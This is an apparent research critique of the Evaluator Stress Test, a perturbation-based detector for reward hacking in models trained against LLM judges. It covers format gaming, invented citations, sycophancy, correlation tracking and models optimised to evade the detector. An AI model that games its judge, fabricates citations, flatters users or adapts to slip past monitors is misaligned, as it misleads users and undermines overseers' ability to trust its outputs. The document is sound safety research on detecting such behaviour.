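Akter and colleagues report that their system's correlation tracker raises the alarm a median of three checkpoints before people notice a decline in quality. They count quality as having declined once people prefer the trained model's responses in fewer than half of comparisons. In the summarisation runs, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. For the Llama judge, it fell from 0.79 to 0.58. The tracker raised the alarm at checkpoint 4 for GPT-4 and checkpoint 3 for Llama.

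The alarms at checkpoints 4 and 3 could not have happened under the paper's own protocol, which reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration to normal variation and starts detection at checkpoint 6. An alarm at checkpoint 3 would need a baseline that included later checkpoints. If the two runs had the median lead of three checkpoints, people would have noticed the decline at checkpoints 7 and 6. Detection from checkpoint 6 would then have given one checkpoint's warning in the first run and none in the second. The protocol also specifies a sliding window of 50 checkpoints, but the runs had only ten.

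The tracker also has a practical drawback, because people must score some new responses to measure how well a judge agrees with human scores on them. Akter and colleagues, however, describe the system as needing no further human labels after calibration, apart from occasional audits. A developer who collects human scores at every checkpoint could use them to look for falling quality directly.

The correlation can also fall without any gaming of the judge. If training makes nearly all responses good, the remaining differences in quality are small, so random disagreements between the judge and the raters account for more of the variation in scores and lower the correlation.

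Tracking format sensitivity across checkpoints could in principle give a warning without new human scores. The paper does not report how G or format sensitivity changed over a training run, so nobody knows whether a rise would come before people notice a problem.

### The reinforcement-learning study

The paper also reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from games, simulated robots and other environments, but these figures do not measure how well perturbation works. An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), had already reported them, category by category, as the results of six rule-based detectors, none of which uses perturbation. One of these detectors compares an agent's reward with its real success at the task, and another looks for unusual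 sequences of actions.

### When gaming is rare

A detector's precision falls as gaming gets rarer. The table shows this effect in a hypothetical sample of 10,000 responses, using the abstract's recall of 78.6% and the false positive rate of 6.2%.

| Share of responses gamed | Gamed and flagged | Honest but flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1,336 | 515 | 72% |
| 5% | 393 | 589 | 40% |
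| 1% | 79 | 614 | 11% |

When fewer than about 7% of responses are gamed, most flags are wrong. If 1% are gamed, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.8% for half the flags to be right.

Akter and colleagues also measured a false positive rate of 3.2% on responses that had genuinely improved. At that rate, about 20% of flags would be correct when 1% of responses are gamed. This is better, but still a poor basis for punishing individual responses. The problem is worst for an early warning system, because gaming is usually rare when it starts.

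Real rates of gaming vary widely, so a developer can't assume that the rate in a new run will be close to the 17% in the EST study. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that AI agents improved their results illegitimately 21% to 76% of the time, depending on the agent. In Su's study, only one of sixteen training runs went badly wrong.

The share of flagged responses can still be useful when individual flags are not. If recall and the false positive rate are known, then

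share gamed = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

If the system flags 18.5% of a batch, the estimated share of gamed responses is (0.185 − 0.062) / (0.786 − 0.062), or about 17%. The estimate is less reliable when gaming is rare. The system would flag 6.2% of an entirely honest batch and 6.9% of a batch in which 1% of responses were gamed. Telling these batches apart would take nearly 5,000 responses, even if the false positive rate were known exactly. If the true false positive rate were 3.2% rather than 6.2%, the formula would give a negative share for a batch with 1% gaming.

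### Acting on the flags during training

Akter and colleagues also tested the three interventions that flags can trigger during training: a format penalty on flagged responses, judge randomisation and data filtering. They measured success by how often people preferred the trained model's responses. The paper's two tables of results together cover every combination of the three interventions.

| Intervention | Human win rate |
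|---|---|
| None | 52.1% |
| Format penalty | 60.4% |
| Judge randomisation | 58.7% |
| Data filtering | 56.3% |
| Penalty and filtering | 57.6% |
| Randomisation and filtering | 57.2% |
| Penalty and randomisation | 60.0% |
| All three | 60.4% |
| Extra compute, no detector | 54.2% |
| Extra filtering, no detector | 53.8% |

All three interventions together raised the win rate by 8.3 percentage points. Extra compute alone raised it by 2.1 points, so most of the gain must have come from something else. The correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores was also higher at the end, at 0.82 compared with 0.61.

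The two tables conflict on which interventions matter. In one, the format penalty alone does as well as all three interventions together, which would make the other two unnecessary. In the other, removing judge randomisation from the full set lowers the win rate to 57.6%, 2.8 points below the penalty alone. For both tables to be right, filtering would have to harm a model that had only the penalty but slightly help one that had both the penalty and randomisation.

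Chance is a simpler explanation. The paper does not report how many comparisons each win rate is based on. With 300 comparisons each, the standard error would be 2.8 points for a rate near 60% and 4 points for the difference between two such rates. Gaps of two or three points could then easily arise by chance, while the overall gain of 8.3 points would be about twice its standard error.

The experiment also lacks a control to show whether the detector was needed. A developer could vary the judge from the first step, or apply a simple penalty on heavy formatting, without a detector. Akter and colleagues tested extra compute and extra filtering without the detector, but not the penalty or judge randomisation. The results therefore suggest that the interventions helped, but not that perturbation was needed to decide when to use them.

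Results from labelled examples are also weak evidence of how well a detector will curb gaming during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to this.

### Replications and newer models

No other team seems to have published a replication of the EST language-model study. Akter and colleagues say they have released their labelled data, but in the published paper they still promise the code "upon acceptance". *EST-PRM* (2026) cites EST and applies stress tests to process reward models, which score the individual steps of an answer. These models are a different kind of judge, so the paper would not settle the questions about the original results.

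Replication is feasible in this field. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) repeated another team's test of a language model as a detector, using the prompt that team had released. The AUROC was 0.951, compared with 0.947 in the original test. At a false positive rate of 5%, recall was 71.3%, compared with 61.9% in the original. Measuring recall at the same false positive rate makes detectors easier to compare, and a replication of EST could do the same.

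It would also need newer models, because GPT-4, Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2 date from 2023 and 2024, and both judges and the models that could replace EST have changed since then. The best of the six language models that Quan and colleagues used as detectors had an AUROC of 0.962 over all the data, and two of the six classified about 95% of style-gaming examples correctly. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts of tool use than on other sources.

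These results come from different data, much of it with roughly equal numbers of gamed and clean examples, so they can't be compared with EST's. They still give reason to ask whether scoring ten rewrites of a response reveals more than having a good model read it once. Running both detectors on the same responses could answer this.

### A test bed with known biases

Human labels of gaming are open to dispute because nobody knows exactly what a judge is rewarding. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. In their test bed, CHERRL, one judge scores each response against a list of criteria, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature. The model is trained on the total, and the first score stands in for true quality. That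 score excludes the planted bias, though it still comes from a language model with its own biases.

The planted features were particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed three-part structure. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on each of two datasets, one of instructions and one of health questions. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs, with the total reward climbing while the first judge's score fell or levelled off.

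The researchers dated the start of gaming to the first training step at which the bonus made up a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. They tried twelve pairs of cut-offs for these conditions and used the step that came up most often. The start ranged from step 68 to step 478. Gaming started sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers, because training then reinforced both together.

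A detector can be graded on timing when the step at which gaming began is known. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs, compares early and late responses and narrows down when a suspicious habit began. The agent does not see the separate scores or the planted bias. Its best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which read three responses at each of 16 steps, missed the gaming in three of the six runs. Wang and colleagues cite EST but did not test any detector based on perturbation.

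Such a test would be informative because the right answer is easy to work out. If a response has earned the bonus for its three-part structure, and all five format perturbations break up that structure and change nothing else, each copy loses 0.5, so the format sensitivity is 0.5. Paraphrases that keep the layout lose nothing, so G is close to 1 and EST flags the response. This kind of gaming developed slowly on the instruction data, where its estimated start ranged from step 301 to step 443 across the twelve pairs of cut-offs. The slow development would leave time to see whether G rises before the first judge's score falls.

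A response could earn the bonus by ending with a sentence that praises the response. Changing the layout leaves that sentence in place, so the format sensitivity is zero. If three of the five paraphrases drop the sentence, the content sensitivity is 0.3. G is then zero, and EST classifies the response as honest.

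## The assumption that genuine quality survives reformatting

When researchers plant a bias in a judge, they know that the favoured layout adds nothing to a response's quality, because they created the bonus themselves. With ordinary responses, an evaluator has to infer this. The Evaluator Stress Test (EST) gets from a change in score to a verdict of gaming in four steps:

1. Changing the layout leaves the response's true quality the same.
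2. The judge gives the new version a lower score.
3. Part of the original score therefore came from something other than quality.
4. The model that wrote the response therefore gamed the judge.

Repeated scoring can establish that a response's score really dropped after reformatting, but the drop does not prove reward gaming. The layout may have been part of the response's quality, the judge may be wrong about the plain version instead of the original, or the judge may favour a layout that no model has learned to exploit.

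Researchers who train reward models often start from the same assumption. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, write it as a condition that a robust reward model should meet:

r ⊥ z

Here r is the reward model's score, z stands for features that have no causal influence on the true reward, and ⊥ means the two are independent. Their examples of z are length and style. In mathematics these are plausible choices, since a correct solution doesn't become more correct when it gets longer. The condition is hard to dispute, but someone has to decide which features belong in z, and layout doesn't belong there when it affects the true reward, as it sometimes does.

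### When layout is part of the answer

Suppose someone asks how to replace a bicycle's inner tube and gets twelve numbered steps. If a rewriter runs the steps together into one paragraph, every instruction is still there, so the copy should pass EST's check that the meaning hasn't changed. But a reader who looks away to carry out step 7 will struggle to find their place again. The numbered version is better, and a good judge should score it higher.

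Reformatting can make a response less useful. If a table comparing three phones on price, weight and battery life is rewritten as prose, it can keep all nine facts, but readers take longer to find the lightest phone. Removing a code block can do more harm. A chat window may then display the code without its indentation, which Python uses to mark which lines belong together, so the copied program may not run. The clearest case is a prompt that asks for headings, because removing them breaks the user's instruction, and a good judge would take that into account.

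EST records each of these drops as format sensitivity. Its validity check can't catch the problem because it compares the rewrite with the original response and ignores the prompt, but whether a layout helps depends on what the user asked for. Reber and colleagues similarly note that a recipe can be a helpful answer to a question about cooking but not to one about history.

Akter and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty when they suggest that F1 is slightly lower on instruction following than on summaries because a model that adds useful headers "may be genuinely improving". The gap is too small to support any explanation, but a model that adds useful headers may still be improving.

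Useful layout can trigger a flag. In an invented example, readers rate a numbered recipe 8.0 and the same recipe in prose 7.2. The judge's scores are close, at 8.1 and 7.1, so the format sensitivity is 1.0. If the content sensitivity is 0.3, the gaming score G is 1.0 / 1.3, or 0.77. This is above the threshold of 0.6, so EST flags the recipe. But readers' own ratings fell by 0.8, so only 0.2 points of the judge's drop are unjustified. Using 0.2 as the format sensitivity would give a G of 0.4, and EST would not flag the recipe.

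### What readers prefer

How often this happens depends on how much people value layout. Votes on sites such as Chatbot Arena provide the largest body of evidence. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced "style control" there, an adjustment that removes the influence of length and formatting from the ranking. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied a similar adjustment to Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. Their model of a vote is

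P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f × Δ_f).

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and σ is the function that turns a difference into a probability. Δ_f is the difference between the two responses in some feature f, such as the amount of bold type, and γ_f measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. The adjusted ranking uses only the β terms. Anyone who reads it as a ranking of quality is therefore assuming, as EST does, that layout isn't part of quality.

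In 137,113 votes, a response with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, so it would have a 54% chance in an otherwise even contest. The increase in odds was 9.1% for headers and 6.6% for lists. Formatted responses also tend to be longer, and the increase for bold type fell to 11% once the researchers controlled for length and language.

The formatting adjustment moved one model, mistral-large-2512, from 3rd place to 24th. The adjustment corrects a bias if voters were swayed by appearance, but it discards real quality if the formatting made the model's answers easier to use. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that their data can't separate the two explanations. They also compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes. If formatting only biased voters, adjusting for it should have brought the ranking closer to these benchmarks,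 but the correlation fell slightly on all seven. Every drop was within the margin of error, and tests of maths, science and programming wouldn't measure the value of a readable layout anyway.

The value of a format also seems to depend on the task. Across all votes, code blocks had no detectable association with winning. But they were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding prompts, 16.8% higher odds on requests for lists or tables, and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. These figures are only suggestive, because the researchers sorted prompts with unvalidated keyword rules and about a third of the prompts fitted no category. They do match the hard cases above, in that removing code blocks is a fair way to test an essay but a poor way to test a program.

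Some research on learning also suggests that layout can help readers as well as please them. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues, which covered 103 studies and 12,201 people. It found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember more of the material and apply it better. The studies used teaching materials, so the size of the benefit may differ for chatbot answers.

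*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates what users value from 115,396 votes in Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A language model scored each response for accuracy, so the researchers could compare layouts at the same measured accuracy. For a user with average tastes and an average prompt, a response with a table beats an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time. A response with one standard deviation more headers, lists or bold type wins less than 52% of the time. EST's assumption is therefore close to correct on average for these features.

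Users disagree more than the averages suggest. By the same estimates, 42% of users prefer the response without the table, and 46% dislike emoji. The researchers could not follow individual users, so some of this variation may come from the same person wanting different things on different days. A drop in score after a table is removed therefore matches most readers' preferences, but not those of a large minority. An evaluator who calls a layout useless has to specify which readers it is useless for, and "true quality" usually means the average reader's preference.

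Length is a separate problem. In Fradkin and colleagues' model, a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, people chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. The two studies probably differ because longer answers in an arena often contain more useful material, whereas much of the added length in the rewrites was padding. Judges that reward padding therefore seem to be wrong, but EST's format perturbations don't remove the padding.

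In the pairs that varied structure, people chose the structured version about as often as the reward models scored it higher. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models to reward structure less, the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. With 100 pairs, that rise could be chance, but there is no sign that the training helped. The paper's appendix also lists the instruction for removing flattery as the one for removing structure. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the pairs do not isolate structure.

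### A gap in the theorem

Suppose now that the new layout really does leave quality unchanged. It is still a further step to conclude that the judge overrated the original. Akter and colleagues' theorem on overrating is meant to justify it. J and H are again the judge's score and the true quality, and T(y) is a reformatted copy of the response. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- A valid rewrite changes true quality by at most δ, except with a small probability α.
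- The validity check misclassifies at most a share β of rewrites.

If G is above the threshold τ, the theorem states that

average of J(y) − H(y) ≥ τ / (1 − τ) × Δcnt − δ − β × M,

where Δcnt is the content sensitivity and M is the largest change in score that any rewrite causes. (The earlier, shorter version of this bound left out the last term.) The proof starts by rearranging the condition on G. As long as the denominator of G is positive, G can exceed τ only if

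Δfmt > τ / (1 − τ) × Δcnt,

where Δfmt is the format sensitivity. Next, the proof replaces H(y) with H(T(y)), at a cost of at most δ, and adds and subtracts J(T(y)):

J(y) − H(y) ≥ [J(y) − J(T(y))] + [J(T(y)) − H(T(y))] − δ.

The average of the first bracket is the format sensitivity, which the condition on G has already bounded from below. The second bracket is the judge's error on the reformatted copy, and it is missing from the final result. The proof's justification for the last step is that H(T(y)) is close to H(y), but this concerns true quality and doesn't constrain the score J(T(y)). Dropping the bracket is safe only if it is zero or positive.

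A simple case shows what happens when it is negative. People rate both the original and the plain version 8. The judge gives the original 8 and the plain version 5, and the content sensitivity is 1. The format sensitivity is then 3, so G is 3 / 4, or 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.6. Suppose every rewrite is valid, so β is zero. With δ at its maximum of 0.15, the theorem puts the judge's overrating at

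1.5 × 1 − 0.15 = 1.35

or more. The true figure is zero, because the judge and the readers both gave the original 8. The judge's only mistake was to underrate the plain version by three points. A real judge might do this if its grading instructions reward clear organisation and it fails to recognise good organisation in prose.

No formula that uses only differences between scores can guarantee that a judge overrates a response, unless another premise ties the judge's scale to the human one. Suppose a developer subtracts ten from every score that a reward model gives. The differences between scores stay the same, so G, the content sensitivity and the bound do too, but J(y) − H(y) falls by ten.

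The premise that repairs the theorem is that the judge does not, on average, underrate the reformatted copies. If it underrates them by at most u points on average, the corrected bound is

average of J(y) − H(y) ≥ τ / (1 − τ) × Δcnt − δ − β × M − u.

In the example, u is 3, so the bound becomes −1.65, which is true but uninformative. An evaluator can estimate u only by having people rate some of the reformatted copies on the judge's scale. Those ratings would also show whether the rewrites changed quality, so they would test both assumptions.

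The bound has some smaller weaknesses. It contains no term for α, the chance that a valid rewrite changes quality by more than δ. The maximum of 0.15 for δ may come from subtracting EST's similarity threshold of 0.85 from one, but similarity between texts is not a measure of quality in rating points. The bound is also negative whenever content sensitivity is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing in the paper's main example of gaming, where the judge overrated the response by 3.1 points.

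Without the extra premise, EST can still support the weaker conclusion that the judge overrates the original relative to the plain copy, provided quality stayed the same. This matters in training because reinforcement learning responds to differences in reward. A judge that gives 8 to bullets and 5 to equally good prose will push a model towards bullets even if 8 is the right score for the bulleted version. Gaming means a rise in score without a matching rise in quality, so a model that moved from prose to bullets in this example has gamed its judge, while one that had always used bullets has not. EST would give both models the same G if their final responses were identical.

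### A biased judge or a model that exploits it

A high G does not show how a text came to be formatted the way it is. A recipe from a cookbook printed in 1990 can have a high G, even though the cook who wrote it could not have been trying to please a language model. If the judge gives higher scores to numbered lists, the recipe's score will drop when the numbers are removed.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives two examples in which GPT-4 ranked response B above response A, then ranked A above B once A had bold type or lists. In one example, both responses solved a maths problem correctly, but B was more rigorous. In the other, B had more depth. No one had trained a model against GPT-4 to produce these responses, so the examples show a weakness that a model could exploit. Detecting exploitation requires evidence of how the model changed.

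A simple calculation shows what that evidence must include. Suppose a judge adds b points for bullets, readers think bullets are worth h points, and training raises the share of bulleted responses from p₀ to p₁. If nothing else changes, the part of the average score's rise that quality does not justify is

unearned rise = (b − h) × (p₁ − p₀).

The table applies this to three invented training runs.

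| Case | Judge's bonus (b) | Value to readers (h) | Bulleted before and after | Unearned rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model learns a useful layout | 0.3 | 0.3 | 40%, 90% | 0 |
| Model exploits the judge | 0.3 | 0 | 40%, 90% | 0.15 |
| Model always used bullets | 0.3 | 0 | 90%, 90% | 0 |

After training, the format sensitivity of a bulleted response is 0.3 in all three cases. Scoring responses from before training as well distinguishes the third case from the first two. If the perturbations only remove bullets, average format sensitivity rises from 0.12 to 0.27 in the first two cases and stays at 0.27 in the third. This rise of 0.15 equals the amount the new bullets added to the average score. The comparison still can't distinguish a useful layout from exploitation, because that depends on h, which only readers can supply.

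*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) separates the judge from the model in this way, but studies flattery and agreement instead of layout. The researchers measure how often reward models favour sycophantic responses, and compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. They also draw several responses from the earlier model and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. This shows whether selection by the reward model alone makes responses more or less sycophantic, and the researchers can then check whether training moved the model in the same direction. An evaluator could run the same tests on bullets and headers.

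Even a clear rise between the two models wouldn't prove that the judge caused it, because models can also pick up formatting from human choices. In a sample of the data behind several reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two responses was structured, people had chosen the structured one 65.5% of the time. A model trained on such choices would learn to use more structure without any automated judge. A useful control would be a second training run in which the judge receives every response without formatting. If bullets spread in that run too, the judge's preference for bullets was not the main cause.

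The starting model may not be a clean baseline either. If its training examples came from another model that had already learned to please a judge, it would use heavy formatting from the beginning, and the comparison would miss this inherited exploitation. The comparison also concerns averages, so it can't show whether a single response exploits the judge. In the table's second run, 90 of every 100 responses have bullets after training, but about 40 would have had them anyway, and G does not show which ones.

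### The test on genuine improvements

Akter and colleagues measured a 3.2% false positive rate for EST on responses that had genuinely improved, compared with 5.1% for the baseline in the same experiment. This is the best evidence in EST's favour, because EST would probably raise many more false alarms if its assumption about quality were badly wrong for most responses.

The paper's only example of a legitimate improvement is better content, but EST isn't particularly likely to flag a response with better facts and the same layout. A response that improved because a dense paragraph became a table is a harder case, and the paper doesn't report whether the test included any. It also doesn't report the number of responses, so the precision of the 3.2% is unknown.

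A harder test would use prompts that call for steps, comparisons, code or headings. An evaluator would prepare a plain answer and a formatted answer with the same content for each prompt, and ask readers which serves the request better. EST would score the formatted answers that readers preferred, and every flag would be a false positive. With 200 such answers, a false positive rate of 3.2% would mean about six flags. If EST flagged 60, developers would know not to use it on such prompts.

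### Choosing perturbations for each task

An evaluator can also avoid many of the hard cases by choosing perturbations to suit the task. Akter and colleagues already do this between domains, perturbing the physics for simulated agents and the layout for text. Within text, an evaluator can reasonably turn bullets into prose in a short summary, but should keep the code blocks in a program and the numbered steps in a repair guide.

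A language model could do some of the sorting. To label their training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether each query explicitly or implicitly asked for a list. An evaluator could use a similar prompt to exclude perturbations that would remove something the user wanted.

Another option is to replace one useful layout with another. A rewriter could change "1." to "Step 1", swap the rows and columns of a table, or turn headings into bold lines. Readers would lose very little, so a drop in score would be better evidence of a fault in the judge. But perturbations that are less likely to harm quality usually also remove less of the suspicious feature. In this case the structure remains, so a judge that rewards any visible structure would probably score both versions the same, and the test would miss the most common form of format gaming.

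Choosing by task also puts more weight on the evaluator's opinion of what each task needs. Readers can check that opinion by comparing a sample of original responses for each task with their reformatted copies, without knowing which is which. If they have no preference, the perturbation is fair for that task. If they prefer the originals, the evaluator can drop the perturbation or subtract the readers' average loss from the judge's, as in the recipe example.

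A sample of 100 pairs would be enough to detect only large effects, because the standard error of a preference near 50% would be about five percentage points. We could notice if readers chose the original 65% of the time, but not 54% of the time, which is Fradkin and colleagues' estimate for a table. Detecting a preference that small would take at least 600 pairs per task, and more to do so reliably.

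## Gaming that the perturbation does not disturb

The Evaluator Stress Test (EST) also assumes that a gamed response will lose points when its layout changes. This holds if the points came from the layout, but not if they came from something the rewriter leaves in place, such as a confident false claim, flattery or an invented citation.

### Why the score stays up

Suppose a judge gives a response 8 out of 10, including 2 points for citing a study that doesn't exist. Turning the bullets into paragraphs keeps the citation, and so does paraphrasing, so all ten copies score about 8. Both sensitivities are therefore close to zero, and the gaming score G depends mostly on noise.

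EST's validity checks make this outcome more likely. They compare the copy with the original without checking whether either is true, so a copy that corrected or dropped the false claim should fail them.

Judges often reward such content. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which language model judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones and were influenced by signs of authority. Flattery can also earn reward. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a reward model and tested whether it stuck to correct answers when users disagreed. Its sycophancy rate rose from 34.1% to 67.6%.

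The evidence on citations is more mixed. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve open models on 900 questions, including both base models and models further trained as assistants. In the further-trained models, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with an invented citation from 34% to 74%, compared with 45% when the prompt asked for an equally long answer without mentioning citations. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed. It scored the assistant's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs, largely because the assistant cited more sources, and reformatting an answer doesn't change how many sources it cites.

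Naboulsi's verdict on whether this is reward gaming is "possibly, but not proven". Most of the increase had already appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers and no judge scores the model's own answers. The habit may therefore have started as imitation. A judge that doesn't check sources could still reinforce it later, since models in training tend to exploit flaws that are already common in their answers.

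### The test on three stable exploits

Akter and colleagues tested EST on stable exploits, meaning gaming that keeps its score under perturbation. They built 150 examples each of confident false claims, flattering agreement with the user and invented citations, and three people verified them. The table shows the share each detector caught, with format-dependent gaming for comparison.

| Type of gaming | EST alone | Correlation tracker | Full system |
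|---|---|---|---|
| Format-dependent | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Flattering agreement | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

EST's few detections may be weak evidence of gaming. The paper gives no false positive rate for this test, but if it was near the 6.2% reported elsewhere, EST flags flattering responses only about twice as often as honest ones, compared with about twelve times as often for format gaming. The full system catches only 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points more of the stable exploits than the correlation tracker alone, so the tracker accounts for nearly all of those detections.

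The figures for the stable exploits can't be simple shares of 150 responses. Catching 21 would give 14.0% and catching 22 would give 14.7%, so 14.2% is impossible. The other eight figures don't correspond to whole numbers of responses either. They may all be averages over several runs, although the paper doesn't mention any. The gap between EST and the tracker is too wide for this discrepancy to change the conclusion.

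### How correlation tracking works

At each checkpoint, the tracker takes responses that both the judge and people have scored and calculates the correlation, ρ, between the two sets of scores. It raises the alarm when

drop in ρ > μ + 2σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the drops seen during calibration. In the summarisation runs, the alarms came after drops of 0.15 for the GPT-4 judge and 0.12 for the Llama judge.

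A small example shows why this can catch gaming that EST misses. People rate five responses 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the judge gives the same scores, so ρ is 1. The model then learns to add invented citations to its two weakest responses. The judge gives each 2 extra points, but people's ratings don't change. The judge's scores are now 6, 7, 6, 7 and 8, and ρ falls to 0.76.

If the model then adds invented citations to all five responses, the judge's scores become 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and ρ returns to 1. The tracker registers perfect agreement even though the model is now gaming the judge on every response. Akter and colleagues argue that stable exploits "necessarily" create a divergence that the tracker detects. Such exploits do widen the gap between people's average score and the judge's, but a gap that is the same for every response does not affect a correlation. A developer should therefore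 compare the averages too, which requires people and the judge to score on the same scale.

A correlation also describes a group of responses, so it can't identify which of them are gamed. The paper reports the tracker's recall on individual examples but doesn't explain how the tracker flagged them. It may have compared the judge's score with the human score for each one. If so, it was given most of the information that defines a gamed response, which is one with a high judge score and a low human score.

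The tracker needs fresh human scores, so Akter and colleagues' claim to need none after calibration is true only of EST, which misses stable exploits. Their protocol requires 100 human-rated samples for calibration and includes an optional later audit of 50.

Even 50 new ratings per checkpoint would be few. With 100 ratings at calibration and 50 at the checkpoint, a fall in correlation from 0.84 to 0.69 is about 2.1 standard errors, and a fall from 0.79 to 0.67 is only about 1.5. A second judge would be cheaper than human raters, but it may have the same weaknesses as the first. Beigi and colleagues argue that comparing reward models works poorly for exploits such as flattery, because the models share the biases of their training data.

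### Choosing a perturbation for each exploit

When the gaming involves invented citations, an evaluator can change the references instead of the layout. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers to scientific questions and altered the reference list of one answer in each pair. They then asked four open models, which could not look up the sources, to judge which answer was better. Wrong years or scrambled titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less likely to choose the altered answer. Swapping the web links, so that each title pointed to a different paper, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for only two judges. Impossible years in the future had a smaller effect than wrong years in the past.

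These judges reacted more to how a reference looked than to whether it led to the right paper, which is unsurprising since they couldn't open the links. But judges with access to the source can still make mistakes. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which citation judges accepted claims that the cited passage did not support.

Swapping citations also reverses the logic of EST, because the warning sign is now a score that stays the same. If an evaluator replaces a citation with an irrelevant one and the score doesn't change, the judge isn't checking citations. But the score would also stay the same for an honest response with a real citation, so the swap can reveal a weakness in the judge but not which responses exploit it.

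Finding those responses requires looking up their sources, which is difficult. Naboulsi's automatic search of five databases agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, so a language model with web access had to review the doubtful cases. Perturbation is useful again after the lookup, because deleting a citation known to be fake and rescoring the response shows roughly how many points the citation had added.

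Detecting flattery requires changing the prompt. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) judges sycophancy by what the model would have written if the user had taken the opposite view, so its test keeps the facts the same, reverses the user's stated opinion and has the model answer again. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) first asks the model a neutral question about everyday advice to find its usual position. It then states the opposite preference without argument and counts a change of position as sycophancy.

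That rule is too strict for some advice. If someone says they would hate living alone, that is a good reason to recommend a flatmate. Questions with a correct answer avoid this problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends using them and measuring agreement separately from correctness, since a response can be polite without endorsing a false premise.

These tests show whether the model flatters, but not whether the judge rewards flattery. To test the judge, an evaluator could reverse only the opinion in the prompt and score the same response again. A lower score would suggest that the judge had been rewarding agreement. Some of the drop might be justified, though, because a response that begins "You're right" may no longer make sense.

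To test whether a judge rewards a confident false claim, the evaluator can alter a checkable fact, such as a date. Dev and colleagues' label flips and Hassell and colleagues' inserted errors test judges similarly. If the score stays the same, the judge probably didn't check the date, but someone still has to find out whether the original date was right. A long answer may contain dozens of facts, and the test covers only those the evaluator changes.

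All these tests require someone to guess the exploit in advance. An evaluator who tests citations, opinions and dates could still miss a model that has learned to say it ran the code when it didn't.

### When the model adapts to the detector

Akter and colleagues also tested models optimised with knowledge of EST, and these were harder to catch. Precision fell from 74.2% to 65.9% and recall from 78.6% to 68.7%, while the false positive rate rose from 5.1% to 12.3%.

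The fall in precision understates how much worse the method performed in the second test. The figures imply that about 16% of responses were gamed in the original test and 26% in the second, and precision is higher when gaming is more common. If the share had stayed at 16%, precision would have fallen to about 51%.

The paper reports that precision recovered to 78.1% with a fuller set of defences. But these included a hardened judge, and precision was only 73.4% without it. The fair baseline is the hardened system when no model is trying to evade it, which had 78.9% precision and 79.1% recall. Evasion lowered precision by 0.8 points and recall by 4.8 points from that baseline. This is a good result, but the defences include the correlation tracker, which depends on human scores.

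A model can also drift towards stable exploits without having any information about EST. Suppose a developer uses EST alone and cuts the score of every flagged response by 20%. At the recall rates in the table, format gaming would lose about 15% of its score on average and flattery about 2%. If both had earned the same score before the penalty, training would now favour flattery. Akter and colleagues report that their interventions raised human win rates, but they do not report whether flattery or false claims became more common.

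### Reading the inside of a model

Two methods from 2026 look for gaming in a model's internal calculations, which doesn't require rewriting the response. Adversarial Reward Auditing, by Beigi and colleagues, uses the numbers that a reward model computes just before its final score. The researchers train one language model to find exploits and a small classifier, the auditor, to distinguish them from responses that people preferred. In later training, the auditor reduces the reward for responses that look like exploits.

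The researchers compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits that had similarly high rewards, averaging 0.91 and 0.89. On average, the auditor put the probability that a response was genuine at 0.89 for the first group and 0.21 for the second. GPT-4, which read only the text, put it at 0.78 and 0.34. When the auditor adjusted the rewards, Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy rate ended at 36.4% instead of 67.6%, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

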